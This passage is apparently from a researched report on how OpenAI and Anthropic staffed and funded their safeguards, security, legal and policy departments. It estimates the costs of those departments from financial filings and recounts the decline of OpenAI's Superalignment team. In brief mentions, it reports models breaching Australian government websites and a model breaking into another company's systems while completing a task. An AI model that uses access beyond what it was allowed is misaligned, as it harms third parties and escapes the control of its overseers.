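| OpenAI, government affairs | Anna Makanju | 2021 to 2024 | Facebook | OpenAI global impact, then OpenAI Foundation |
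| OpenAI, government affairs | Chris Lehane | from 2024 | Haun Ventures, earlier Airbnb | – |
| Anthropic, safeguards | Vinay Rao | from September 2023 | Google | Technology chief of ROOST |
| Anthropic, threat intelligence | Jacob Klein | current head | Coinbase, earlier Google | – |
| Anthropic, security | Jason Clinton | from April 2023 | Google | Deputy to Gudanets |
| Anthropic, security | Vitaly Gudanets | after May 2025 | Netflix, earlier Google | – |
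| Anthropic, legal | Jeff Bleich | from August 2025 | Cruise and law firms | Anthropic international envoy |
| Anthropic, legal | Elena Leichty | after Bleich | Promoted (joined 2023) | – |
| Anthropic, government affairs | Jack Clark | 2021 to March 2026 | Co-founder, earlier OpenAI | Anthropic head of public benefit |
| Anthropic, government affairs | Sarah Heck | from March 2026 | Stripe | – |
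| Anthropic, government affairs | Tino Cuéllar | from August 2026 | Carnegie Endowment | – |

### The count by origin

Nine of the 18 came from large technology companies, counting any with thousands of employees, such as the payments company Stripe and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Five came from inside the two companies, counting Clark, a co-founder. Kwon and Lehane came from investment firms and Cuéllar from a think tank. Bleich had worked at law firms and at Cruise, a self-driving car company.

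Two people could be grouped differently. Chang worked for Amazon's cloud business before becoming OpenAI's second lawyer, he told Bloomberg Law (*OpenAI Legal Chief Moves Nimbly When Copyright Backlash Hits*, 2025). Heck ran external affairs at Anthropic before the company put her in charge of public policy, a change SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in March.

Nobody in the table moved straight from government, but at least five had worked in it earlier. Makanju spent eight years in the Obama administration, according to the Obama Foundation's *Anna Makanju*. Bleich was special counsel to Obama, according to Stanford Law School's *Hon. Jeffrey Bleich*. Heck worked for the National Security Council, and Lehane was a lawyer in the Clinton White House. Cuéllar worked in three administrations and sat on California's Supreme Court. In November 2026 OpenAI hired Dan Driscoll, a former Army secretary,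 but as an adviser who doesn't run a department.

Seven of the nine leaders in safeguards, investigations and security came from large technology companies, compared with only two of the nine in law and government affairs. All four of Anthropic's leaders in the first group had worked at Google. Few employers other than the big platforms had dealt with abuse or hacking on a large scale, but a company can find lawyers and lobbyists in any large city.

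Cuéllar came to Anthropic from the trust that can elect a majority of its board. He had been a trustee since January 2026 and stepped down to join the company, as Anthropic announced. The San Francisco Daily Journal's *Former Justice Cuéllar joins Anthropic as global affairs chief* (2026) dates the move to August. If trustees can go on to work for the company, they have a reason to stay on good terms with its managers, which makes the trust a weaker check. There is no sign that the prospect of a job influenced Cuéllar as a trustee.

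A list of leaders is weak evidence about the wider staff. The two companies had roughly 10,000 employees between them in 2026, and those with public biographies tend to be the ones who speak at conferences. OpenAI had about 90 lawyers in October 2025, around 3% of its workforce, and the careers of Kwon and Chang are almost no guide to those of the others.

The few people at the level below whose careers are known came from varied backgrounds. Colleen Mearn, who runs safeguards enforcement at Anthropic, came from YouTube and the audio app Clubhouse, according to the McCourt School of Public Policy's *Colleen Reding Mearn*. Ryn Linthicum, who leads Anthropic's policy on user well-being, came from TikTok (ASU+GSV Summit's *Ryn Linthicum*). At OpenAI, an investigator of Chinese operations came from an Australian policy institute, according to the company.

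### Written rules and published investigations

Willner started at Facebook in 2008, helping users reset their passwords. According to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's profile *Dave Willner*, he then joined Facebook's first team of moderators, wrote its first systematic content policies and built the team that maintained them. Moderators need written standards once there are too many of them to settle hard cases by talking to each other. Willner later built Airbnb's community policy team, and began advising OpenAI after leaving Airbnb in 2021.

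While Willner led trust and safety, OpenAI replaced its product reviews with monitoring after launch, the usual approach at social networks. OpenAI already had detailed guidelines, though, and ChatGPT would probably have forced the change anyway, so his experience may have improved the new system without being the reason for it.

Anthropic regularly publishes figures on bans and appeals, a practice that may also come partly from its staff's earlier jobs. Rao had led regulatory compliance reporting at YouTube, according to Tech Policy Press' *Vinay Rao*, and Mearn had set up transparency reports at Clubhouse.

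Nimmo's career is the clearest case of a practice moving from one employer to the next. Zakrzewski traced it for The Washington Post in *Meet the Russian troll hunter who doesn’t trust kettles in US hotels*. In 2019, at the research firm Graphika, Nimmo published a report on Spamouflage, a network of fake accounts that China used to attack protesters in Hong Kong. Facebook hired him in February 2021 to lead its threat investigations, and there he exposed China-based accounts that posed as liberal Americans before the 2022 midterm elections.

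Nimmo joined OpenAI in February 2024. About three months later, the company published a report on propaganda operations from Russia, China, Iran and Israel that had used its tools. By October it had disrupted 20 operations and deceptive networks that year. Nimmo also brought the Breakout Scale, a way of grading such operations that he had developed at Graphika, a small research firm, before the 2020 election. Anthropic now uses the same scale.

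OpenAI adopted the practice long before it had a comparable team. In late 2024 Nimmo was one of only a handful of people investigating threats there full time, while Meta had far more. Darren Linvill, who studies disinformation at Clemson University, said Nimmo "has certain incentives to downplay the impact" because he works for a corporation. Publishing a report at least lets other researchers check some of the evidence.

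Before joining Anthropic, Jacob Klein designed Google's approach to countering violent extremism, then built Coinbase's trust and safety organisation, including its threat investigations, according to RSA Conference's *Jacob Klein*. Part of his team's work at Anthropic is to look for new ways around the company's own safeguards.

### Protection against insiders

Clinton spent more than a decade at Google, where he last worked on protecting Chrome's infrastructure from advanced persistent threats. Such threats are skilled attackers, often working for governments, who try to stay inside a network unnoticed. Databricks' *Jason Clinton* describes a broad job at Anthropic that includes detecting attacks, compliance and the security of buildings. By 2024 he was recommending that AI developers adopt the large technology companies' defences, along with confidential computing to protect against insiders.

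Google has long required a second engineer to approve changes to its code, and Anthropic requires a second person to approve access to model weights. Clinton may have brought this practice from Google, but the evidence is much weaker than in Nimmo's case, because many companies use such controls and RAND's report recommended them to every AI developer.

Stuckey spent a decade at Palantir, which supplies data analysis software to armies and intelligence agencies. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Brings On Security Executive Dane Stuckey From Palantir* (2024) reported that he would share the top security job with Knight. Fortune (2024) wrote that any mention of Palantir raises "red flags" for many people in technology. OpenAI's later clearance rules resemble a military contractor's, but there is no direct evidence that Stuckey brought the idea from Palantir.

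### State-level campaigning

At Airbnb, Lehane learned to fight local regulation. In 2015 he helped the company defeat Proposition F, a San Francisco ballot measure that would have restricted short-term rentals. At OpenAI he has taken a similar approach to state governments, including with the California ballot measure on children's use of AI.

He calls his strategy "reverse federalism". OpenAI tries to get large states to adopt similar rules, which then work as a national standard even if Congress passes nothing. *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (Curi, 2026) reports that the company has influenced the transparency laws in California and New York. Since OpenAI first wanted federal protection from state rules, the strategy looks like a second choice.

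The strategy needs people with local connections. In September 2026 OpenAI hired Jessica Schumer from Amazon for the Northeast and Caulder Harvill-Childs from Meta for the Southeast. Schumer worked in the Obama administration and is the daughter of the Senate's Democratic leader. Harvill-Childs worked for the Republican speaker of Georgia's House. A third recruit, Thomas MacLellan, handles state policy on cyber defence.

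California matters most because of its size and its AI laws. OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, Ann O'Leary, was once chief of staff to Governor Newsom, according to her former law firm, Jenner & Block (*Ann O'Leary, Senior Government and Public Policy Litigation Leader, Joins OpenAI*, 2026). Anthropic's Cuéllar co-led the state's working group on frontier AI.

Lehane also uses election campaign methods. *OpenAI's policy chief sets five AI tests for 2028* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes his memo on AI in the 2028 presidential race, which Politico published the day before the 2026 midterms. He had tracked how often Democratic advertisements mentioned data centres, which OpenAI wanted to rename "compute campuses". In his own polling, 66% of voters supported continued AI development and 24% favoured a pause. The 66% included 53% who wanted stronger safeguards, so reading it as support for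 OpenAI's position on regulation would be misleading.

### Turnover and moves between the companies

Willner left the top trust and safety job after a year and a half. He said on LinkedIn that he had to choose between young children and "a super intense job", according to The Decoder. OpenAI gave up looking for a successor and divided responsibility for safety among the Safety Systems, Superalignment and Preparedness teams (TechYes' *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023)). Heidecke, who later led Safety Systems, left in 2026, and Saachi Jain became interim head, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*.

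Other posts have also changed hands quickly. In October, The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s Singapore-based APAC policy head leaving job after 6 months, source says* (2026) reported that OpenAI's policy head for Asia and the Pacific was leaving after six months. The company had apologised that month because its models had breached Australian government websites. Its chief communications officer left in January 2026, and Lehane also ran that team until OpenAI recruited Jill Hazelbaker from Uber. Constantin's *‘Most profound shift of our lifetime’* (2026) reports that she had turned the job down in the spring.

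Rao left Anthropic to build open-source tools for safety teams at ROOST. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research, resigned to do work closer to his values (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Safeguards Lead Sharma Steps Down Over Values and Risk*). The company has kept some former department heads in other roles. Clinton became deputy to Gudanets (Hill's *Anthropic Expands Security Team With CISO Hire From Netflix*). Bleich became an international envoy when Leichty took over the legal department (Legal Business' *Anthropic names new general counsel as current GC steps into policy role*).

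Most known moves between the two companies have been from OpenAI to Anthropic. Clark left OpenAI to help found Anthropic, and Willner has advised Anthropic, according to The Org's *Dave Willner*. Andrea Vallone, who had studied how ChatGPT should respond to distressed or emotionally dependent users, joined Anthropic to work under Jan Leike, a former head of safety research at OpenAI (The Decoder). Dylan Scandinaro left Anthropic to become OpenAI's head of preparedness (TechYes, *OpenAI poached its new safety executive from Anthropic*). These moves spread knowledge of what works, but they may also lead both companies to overlook the same problems.

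### What experience was worth

Chang's account of OpenAI's legal department shows the problems a lack of experience can cause. He said that in the first year his team was reacting to events and "just trying to survive". Privacy investigations came first, then six copyright suits in about six months. OpenAI hired its first litigator, Renny Hwang, from Google just after the first of those suits. Hwang had managed Google's successful defence against Oracle in a copyright case over computer code that reached the Supreme Court, which gave him knowledge that a newcomer to copyright would have needed years to gain. He had also already worked with one of the law firms that now defend OpenAI.

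Nimmo produced his first report three months after he arrived, another example of how experience can speed up the work. Katrina Mulligan, who leads national security policy at OpenAI, argued that investigators build "muscle memory" by catching clumsy operations before they face sophisticated ones. Recruits from Meta and Google already had years of this practice.

The worry is that they also brought the priorities of social media and consumer products, where safety mostly means removing bad content without driving users away. OpenAI's 2022 moderation classifier, which used social-network categories, is some evidence of this.

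In the best-known complaint from a former employee, Leike wrote when he left in May 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to The Next Web. He was criticising the company's priorities in general, and many of the people who set them had been there from the start. Kevin Weil, a product chief who came from Instagram and Twitter, had been at OpenAI for less than two years when he left in April 2026 (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Former Product Chief and Sora Head Leave Company* (2026)). So he arrived around the time Leike left, too late to have caused the problem Leike described.

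Willner gave family reasons for his own departure, so it doesn't support the worry either. Chloé Bakalar, formerly Meta's chief ethicist, left OpenAI's top ethics job within a year without a public announcement, according to the Financial Times' *OpenAI’s head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining*. Her exit could mean that a recruit from social media had too much influence, too little, or a better offer.

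A more serious limit is that the experience people brought from older companies covered only problems those companies had already faced. Facebook had years of practice with propaganda, and Google with hackers, but neither had a tested procedure for a model that breaks into another company's systems while trying to finish a task.

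## What the new departments cost

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has disclosed how much it spends on safeguards, security, legal work or government affairs. But the main figures in both companies' accounts are public, and they set an upper bound on what these departments could have cost.

Anthropic's figures come from the S-1 it filed in October 2026 and an amended version a week later, which added results for July to September. OpenAI has not published its accounts, so its figures come from audited statements for 2024 and 2025 that a journalist saw, as reported in Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (2026). The Financial Times verified the documents, and Stan's *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (2026) repeats its totals. OpenAI's figures are probably accurate, but Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* treats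 them as "reported, not filed" because investors can't yet look them up in an official document.

### Anthropic's accounts

The figures below, in billions of dollars, come from Franzen's *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The totals and the line for everything else are calculated from those figures.

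| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1.16 | 16.29 |
| Compute and infrastructure | 2.33 | 8.95 |
| Personnel | no figure | 3.15 |
| Sales, marketing and partnerships | no figure | 3.17 |
| Everything else | no figure | about 1.71 |
| Total operating expenses | about 3.30 | about 16.98 |
| Operating loss | 2.14 | 0.69 |

Anthropic's net losses are a poor guide to its spending because they consisted mostly of accounting charges, which made them far larger than its operating losses. Of the $80.7 billion net loss it reported for the first half of 2026, $72.4 billion came from revaluing convertible notes and similar instruments as the company became more valuable. In 2025, the same kind of charge made up $34 billion of a $42 billion loss, according to *We must pay Google the difference* (Dina, 2026). The remaining $8 billion or so fits the operating loss of more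 than $8 billion given in *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026).

Compute fell from about 71% of Anthropic's spending in the first half of 2025 to 53% a year later. Spending on compute grew less than fourfold, while spending on everything else grew more than eightfold. The new departments were part of that growth, but so were stock-based pay, which rose from $286 million to $2.2 billion, and the sales force (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*).

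*Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's expenses reached $17.5 billion that quarter, more than in the whole first half, on revenue of $17.0 billion. Anthropic attributed the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of compute rented at short notice and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations, neither of which has much to do with the departments.

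### OpenAI's accounts

OpenAI's statements divide its costs by purpose. The figures are again in billions of dollars.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.70 | 13.07 | 3.5 times |
| Cost of revenue | 2.65 | 7.50 | 2.8 times |
| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 | 2.5 times |
| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 | 5.2 times |
| General and administrative | 0.91 | 1.57 | 1.7 times |
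| Total costs | 12.48 | about 34 | 2.7 times |

Cost of revenue is what a company spends to deliver its product, which for OpenAI mostly means running models for customers. General and administrative costs usually include lawyers, lobbyists, accountants and executives. At OpenAI, these costs grew more slowly than any other category, and their share of total costs fell from 7.3% to 4.6%. If the usual classification applies, lawyers and lobbyists together made up less than 5% of OpenAI's 2025 spending, and probably much less, because the category also includes finance and human resources.

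OpenAI's spending on sales and marketing grew fastest in 2025 and took up a rapidly growing share of its budget. Administrative costs grew slowly, which is a little surprising because OpenAI began defending most of its current legal cases that year. Some of the cost of those cases may come in later years.

About half of OpenAI's total costs went to Microsoft, its main supplier of compute. Zitron lists payments of $10.59 billion for research and development, $6.05 billion for cost of revenue, and much smaller sums for sales and administration. Zitron believes the research payment was mostly for training models. The cost-of-revenue payment is the best available figure for what OpenAI spent serving customers, though it may include charges other than compute.

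### How the companies classify safety costs

None of the reported lines is for safeguards, security or safety research. The notes to the accounts may divide the lines further, but the press reports give no figure for this work at either company. Anthropic's main lines mostly describe what it bought, such as compute and employees' time, while OpenAI's describe the purpose of the spending, so the same job can fall under quite different headings at the two companies. The table is an inference from the names of the lines and normal American accounting practice.

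| Cost | Likely line at Anthropic | Likely line at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff who review customers' accounts | Personnel | Cost of revenue |
| Classifiers that check customers' requests | Compute and infrastructure | Cost of revenue |
| Security staff | Personnel | Research or administration |
| Alignment and interpretability researchers | Personnel | Research and development |
| Those researchers' experiments | Compute and infrastructure | Research and development |
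| Lawyers and lobbyists on the staff | Personnel | Administration |
| Outside law firms, lobbying firms and settlements | Everything else | Administration |

OpenAI's research spending rose by more than $11 billion in 2025, but the reported accounts don't show whether any of it went to alignment researchers, because training a larger version of GPT and testing whether it deceives its users both count as research. Similarly, Anthropic's personnel costs could double without the company hiring any new safety researchers.

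A company has some freedom in how it groups its costs, as Cape Fear Advisors pointed out before Anthropic's filing became public. It also has reasons not to report safety spending separately. Investors might ask whether the company could spend less, and critics could complain in any year the figure fell. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz saw similar caution in the filing's wording, arguing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that Anthropic wanted to sound like a normal company and was downplaying its willingness to pay "real costs for safety".

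### The cost of people and the cost of screening

A safeguards budget consists mainly of staff and compute, and their costs change differently as a company grows. For example, a department of 300 people who cost $1 million each would cost $300 million a year. Anthropic's newest constitutional classifiers add roughly 1% to compute, and it measured an overhead of 23.7% for an early version. For a company that spent $8 billion a year on compute for serving customers, the newest classifiers would add about $80 million a year and the early version about $1.9 billion.

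Reported figures can replace most of the invented ones. Doubling Anthropic's personnel costs for the first half and dividing by the roughly 5,300 employees it had at the end of September gives about $1.2 million per employee a year. This is probably too low, because the company had fewer staff in the first half. Doubling its compute costs gives $17.9 billion. That total does not separate training from serving, so the table assumes that half went to serving. For OpenAI, the table uses the $6.05 billion it paid Microsoft under cost of revenue.

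| | 300 employees | Serving compute | Screening at 1% | Screening at 23.7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round numbers | $0.30 billion | $8.0 billion | $0.08 billion | $1.90 billion |
| Anthropic, 2026 rate | $0.36 billion | $8.9 billion | $0.09 billion | $2.12 billion |
| OpenAI, 2025 | no figure | $6.0 billion | $0.06 billion | $1.43 billion |

On these figures, screening that adds about 4% to serving compute costs Anthropic as much as 300 average employees. Reducing the overhead from 23.7% to 1% would save about $2 billion a year, the cost of roughly 1,700 employees, or nearly a third of the company's staff. The saving is partly theoretical, because Anthropic might never have run the expensive version on all of its traffic. Still, a few dozen researchers and engineers built the cheaper system, so this safety research probably saved many times what it cost.

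Anthropic may pay its staff mostly in stock. Stock-based pay came to $2.2 billion in the first half, more than the $1.7 billion in the "everything else" line, so at least some of it must be counted in other lines, most likely personnel. If all of it is in personnel, employees received only about $0.95 billion in cash and benefits, or roughly $360,000 each per year. A 300-person department would then cost about $0.11 billion a year in cash, and shareholders would bear the rest because new stock dilutes their holdings. Anthropic can't reduce its cash spending on compute this way, because cloud companies want to be paid in cash.

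### Estimates for each department

Neither company publishes the staff numbers needed for a fuller estimate, so the assumptions below cover a wide range. They use a workforce of 5,300 for Anthropic and 3,000 for OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is inferred from October 2025, when its roughly 90 lawyers were about 3% of its staff.

| Assumption | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost per employee | $0.8 million | $1.6 million | Assumed, around Anthropic's average |
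| Safeguards staff | 3% of workforce | 8% | Assumed |
| Security staff | 5% | 10% | Anthropic's earlier estimate for itself, assumed for OpenAI |
| Legal and compliance staff | 3% | 5% | OpenAI's share of lawyers, with compliance staff assumed |
| Government affairs staff | 1% | 2% | Assumed |
| Screening, added to serving compute | 1% | 5% | Low figure from Anthropic, high figure assumed |
| Outside reviewers, testers and labellers | $20 million | $150 million | Assumed |
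| Security equipment and services | $50 million | $400 million | Assumed |
| Outside law firms | $50 million | $300 million | Assumed |
| Federal lobbying and political gifts, Anthropic | $7 million | $47 million | Reported; only the high figure includes the gifts |
| Federal lobbying, OpenAI | $3 million | $3 million | Reported |

The low estimate of cost per employee accounts for account reviewers and junior security staff, who probably earn far less than star researchers. The high estimate accounts for the smaller workforce in the first half of the year. Known payments to outsiders are far smaller than the assumed ones. OpenAI's Kenyan labelling contracts and Anthropic's 2025 jailbreak bounty together cost less than $300,000, but both companies have surely hired many other contractors since.

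Multiplying these out gives the following yearly costs, in billions of dollars. They leave out frontier safety research and one-off settlements.

| | Anthropic, low | Anthropic, high | OpenAI, low | OpenAI, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | 0.24 | 1.28 | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| Security | 0.26 | 1.25 | 0.17 | 0.88 |
| Legal and compliance | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.12 | 0.54 |
| Government affairs | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
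| Total | 0.7 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 2.4 |
| Share of all spending | 2% | 10% | 1% | 7% |

This comparison puts each company's annual spending at about $34 billion, using OpenAI's spending for 2025 and double Anthropic's for the first half of 2026. At the middle of every range, the new departments cost Anthropic about $2.0 billion and OpenAI about $1.3 billion, or 6% and 4% of their spending.

The high case for Anthropic is hard to believe as a whole and is more useful as a ceiling. It puts a quarter of the workforce in these departments, with about a third of the company's pay, which would leave few people to build and sell Claude. The low case is easier to believe, though it would mean that Anthropic's security team was still near the bottom of the old 5–10% range after the company had started building its own data centres.

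Staff costs make up more than half of the total in both cases, so headcount and pay affect it most. Screening overhead would change the result much only if it were very large. If it were 23.7% instead of 5%, Anthropic's high total would rise to about $5.1 billion, or 15% of its spending.

Government affairs costs far less than the other three departments. Anthropic spends about $7 million a year on federal lobbying, less than its total spending in two hours. The companies' lobbying reports include part of their in-house lobbyists' pay, so a few million dollars appear twice in the table.

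Security costs could rise soon. Anthropic warns in its amended S-1 that it "may imminently meet" its Responsible Scaling Policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The policy recommends SL4 security at a similar threshold, but Anthropic has not promised to reach it unless other developers do too. How much more it spends will therefore depend partly on its competitors.

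### One-off costs and possible losses

Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors is the largest known payment by any of the departments at either company. It equals about a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue of $4.6 billion and three and a half times what the company earned in 2023 and 2024 combined. American accounting rules generally require a company to record a legal loss once it is probable and can be estimated. Anthropic agreed to settle in August 2025, so the charge probably fell in that year's accounts, where it would make up a little under a fifth of the operating loss.

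Adding the settlement to a normal year would nearly double the middle estimate for Anthropic and make the legal department look far more expensive than usual. Leaving it out would also be misleading, because copyright suits keep coming and a company that trains on other people's writing should expect to pay for some of them. Spread over five years, the settlement would add $0.3 billion a year, which is within the range of the assumed bill for outside law firms.

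Other one-off costs are smaller. Anthropic gave $40 million to a political group in an election year, and it may give nothing in 2027 or much more in 2028. Lawyers and accountants spent months preparing the share sale. Some of that work continues, because a listed company must report to investors every quarter and its lawyers must check those reports.

The largest legal costs may be ones the companies never have to pay. OpenAI could owe $8.1 billion in the news publishers' copyright cases, about five times its entire administrative spending in 2025. Anthropic warned investors that a severe AI incident could cause more damage than the insurance industry could cover, according to Franzen. Some of its agreements with outside evaluators also carry unlimited liability for certain claims by third parties, so independent safety testing can itself lead to large costs. A yearly estimate can't sensibly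 include such losses, but the risk of them helps explain why a company would spend heavily on lawyers before anything goes wrong.

### Revenue at risk from enforcement

These estimates leave out the sales a company loses by enforcing its rules. Fried reported that 5% to 7% of Anthropic's revenue came from rule-breaking customers. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, so that share was between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion. Even $1.7 billion is several times the low estimate for running the whole safeguards department for a year.

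The profit at stake was smaller, because Anthropic had to pay for the compute those customers used. In the second quarter, its compute and infrastructure costs were 48% of revenue, according to Rijo, but part of that paid for training models it would have trained anyway. If serving these customers cost between a quarter and a half of what they paid, cutting them all off at the start of the year would have lost Anthropic roughly $0.8 billion to $1.7 billion in profit. Anthropic could have sold some of the freed compute to honest customers, which would have reduced the loss further.

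Anthropic also lost sales in its disputes with the government. Its refusal to drop its limits on military use put a contract worth up to $200 million at risk, and in June it had to take its two newest models off the market for 18 days. Anthropic hasn't published how much it lost from the suspension, but the amount was probably much larger. The company was earning an average of $127 million a day that quarter, though most of its customers could switch to its older models. If lobbyists shortened such a suspension by one day, they might save Anthropic several times what it spends on federal lobbying in a year. That gave the company a purely commercial reason for spending more on government affairs in 2026.

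### Comparison with training and serving models

Compute is much more expensive than all four departments together. The middle estimate for Anthropic's departments is about 11% of its compute and infrastructure costs, and part of that estimate is compute for screening. The middle estimate for OpenAI's departments is about 8% of what it paid Microsoft for research and serving customers. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent more on short-term compute than its departments would cost in a year under the high estimate.

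The split between training and serving is less certain. For every dollar OpenAI paid Microsoft under cost of revenue, it paid about $1.75 for research. Epoch AI's breakdown of AI companies' spending separates research compute from other compute. For Anthropic, however, Epoch relied on figures from The Information, including company projections, and could not separate out staff costs, so the breakdown doesn't show how much Anthropic spent on safety teams either.

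A lack of money probably didn't limit Anthropic's research in 2026. By the end of June it had raised about $141 billion and still had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. That was more than 60 times the middle estimate of what these departments cost, so closing them all would have added very little to what it could spend.

Compute was harder to get. Anthropic told investors that it had at times wanted more than cloud companies were willing to supply, and that compute bought at short notice "currently costs significantly more" than under its long contracts. Every extra percentage point of screening therefore uses capacity that a researcher or a paying customer could have had, and replacing that capacity may cost more than the average price. This hardly matters at 1%, but at 23.7% safeguards would have competed directly with research for the company's scarcest resource.

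Anthropic's long contracts could also make the departments vulnerable if its growth slows. By November it had signed about $895 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, and some require it to pay for capacity it doesn't use. Most of its revenue depends on how much customers use Claude each month. If sales fell well short of the commitments, Anthropic could not easily cut spending on data centres, but it could stop hiring reviewers, security engineers and safety researchers within weeks.

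## What happened to frontier safety research

### The 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to find ways to control a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI system smarter than all humans combined. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, and Jan Leike led it. OpenAI said it had no solution yet and promised the team "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years".

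The Superalignment team never got anything close to the computing power OpenAI had promised it, according to six people familiar with its work. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reports that OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter and let researchers ask for extra chips in between. The team's regular budgets fell far short of the pledge, and managers routinely refused its requests for more. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

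OpenAI had also never explained how to calculate the 20%. One of Kahn's sources thought it could mean 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% at first, with most of the compute coming in the fourth year. The table applies these readings to a hypothetical company whose compute grows 2.5-fold a year, as OpenAI's research spending did in 2025. Each figure is the safety team's share of the company's total compute at the time.

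| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | All four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the original amount every year | 20% | 8% | 3.2% | 1.3% | 3.2% |
| 5% of the original amount every year | 5% | 2% | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| 1% for three years, then 17% | 1% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 1.1% | 0.8% |

The pledge covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so a company could keep such a promise in full and still give the team only about 1% of its compute by the fourth year. On the last reading, OpenAI had not broken the promise when it closed the team in May 2024, provided it later gave the compute to other people doing similar work. The wording may still matter in court, because the eight states suing OpenAI accuse it of breaking a promise about compute for safety research.

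Leike resigned that May, two days after Sutskever's departure. He wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled for compute. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Sam Altman and a staff revolt brought Altman back. Sutskever never returned to work, so the team lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments over compute. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. The team published some research, including experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but had to give up more ambitious ideas.

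OpenAI reassigned the remaining staff, about 25 people. Altman and Greg Brockman publicly thanked Leike and described an approach to safety that put much more emphasis on testing models under development and less on theories about how to control future ones.

### OpenAI's safety teams after Superalignment

By August 2024 OpenAI had lost nearly half of the people who worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the company defines as AI that can do most economically valuable work. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit that April, gave this estimate in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), saying the group had shrunk from about 30 people to 16 as researchers individually gave up. Kokotajlo had lost trust in OpenAI's leaders, so he was not a neutral witness. In the statement Goldman quotes, a spokesperson defended the company's safety record and did not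 dispute his numbers.

Thirty people would have been about 4% of OpenAI's staff at the end of 2023, and sixteen about 2%. The company was growing quickly.

Over the same period, OpenAI's Safety Systems team grew to more than 80 people by November 2024, according to its former head, Lilian Weng, who left that month. The team worked mainly on models that OpenAI was selling or preparing to sell, so its new staff did not replace the people who had studied more distant dangers.

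The two groups overlapped somewhat. Kokotajlo said some former Superalignment staff had moved to teams where they could continue similar work. Goldman lists Todor Markov among those who left. He had led the research on OpenAI's 2022 moderation classifier, a tool for policing customers.

The shift also followed from what Altman and Brockman had said they wanted. Their argument was reasonable, because researchers can check an idea against an existing model, while a theory about a superintelligence may turn out to be useless. But such tests may miss problems that appear only in models more capable than the ones available.

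After closing its Superalignment team, OpenAI also closed its AGI Readiness team in October 2024, when Miles Brundage left, and its Mission Alignment team in February 2026.

In July 2026 OpenAI put all its safety teams under Mia Glaese, who became vice-president of research and safety. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) notes that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader. Johannes Heidecke, who had run Safety Systems since 2024, left as part of the change.

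Putting safety under a research leader could help safety researchers. They might learn about new models earlier and have a senior manager who can argue for their compute. Superalignment lost such a manager when Sutskever stopped coming to work. But the same manager is also responsible for how quickly the models improve, and may have to choose between a safety experiment and a training run that need the same chips.

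Later that month OpenAI reorganised its Preparedness work, which assesses whether models could cause catastrophic harm. The Financial Times reported in August that the company had disbanded the team and divided its work among senior staff in existing teams. An OpenAI spokesperson replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The company said its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

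Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, points out that OpenAI did not dispute the new division of work. She also admits that she should have asked the company for comment before publishing. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report. Whether the team still exists therefore depends mostly on what counts as a team. For safety, it matters more whether anyone has the time and authority to compare risks across subjects, because a model that is fairly good at both hacking and biology might be more dangerous than a specialist in either subject would conclude alone. Jain could do this, but she also has other safety work to manage.

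### The departures and dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Jasmine Wang was a program manager. OpenAI accused them of mishandling sensitive information.

Forlini (2026) describes their different accounts in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the non-profit evaluator that OpenAI brought in to examine the attack. He said the company told him, without putting it in writing, that it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Wang said OpenAI accused her of reading an executive's email. She said the company had given her access to the account for recruiting and had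 not acted when she asked the IT department to remove that access.

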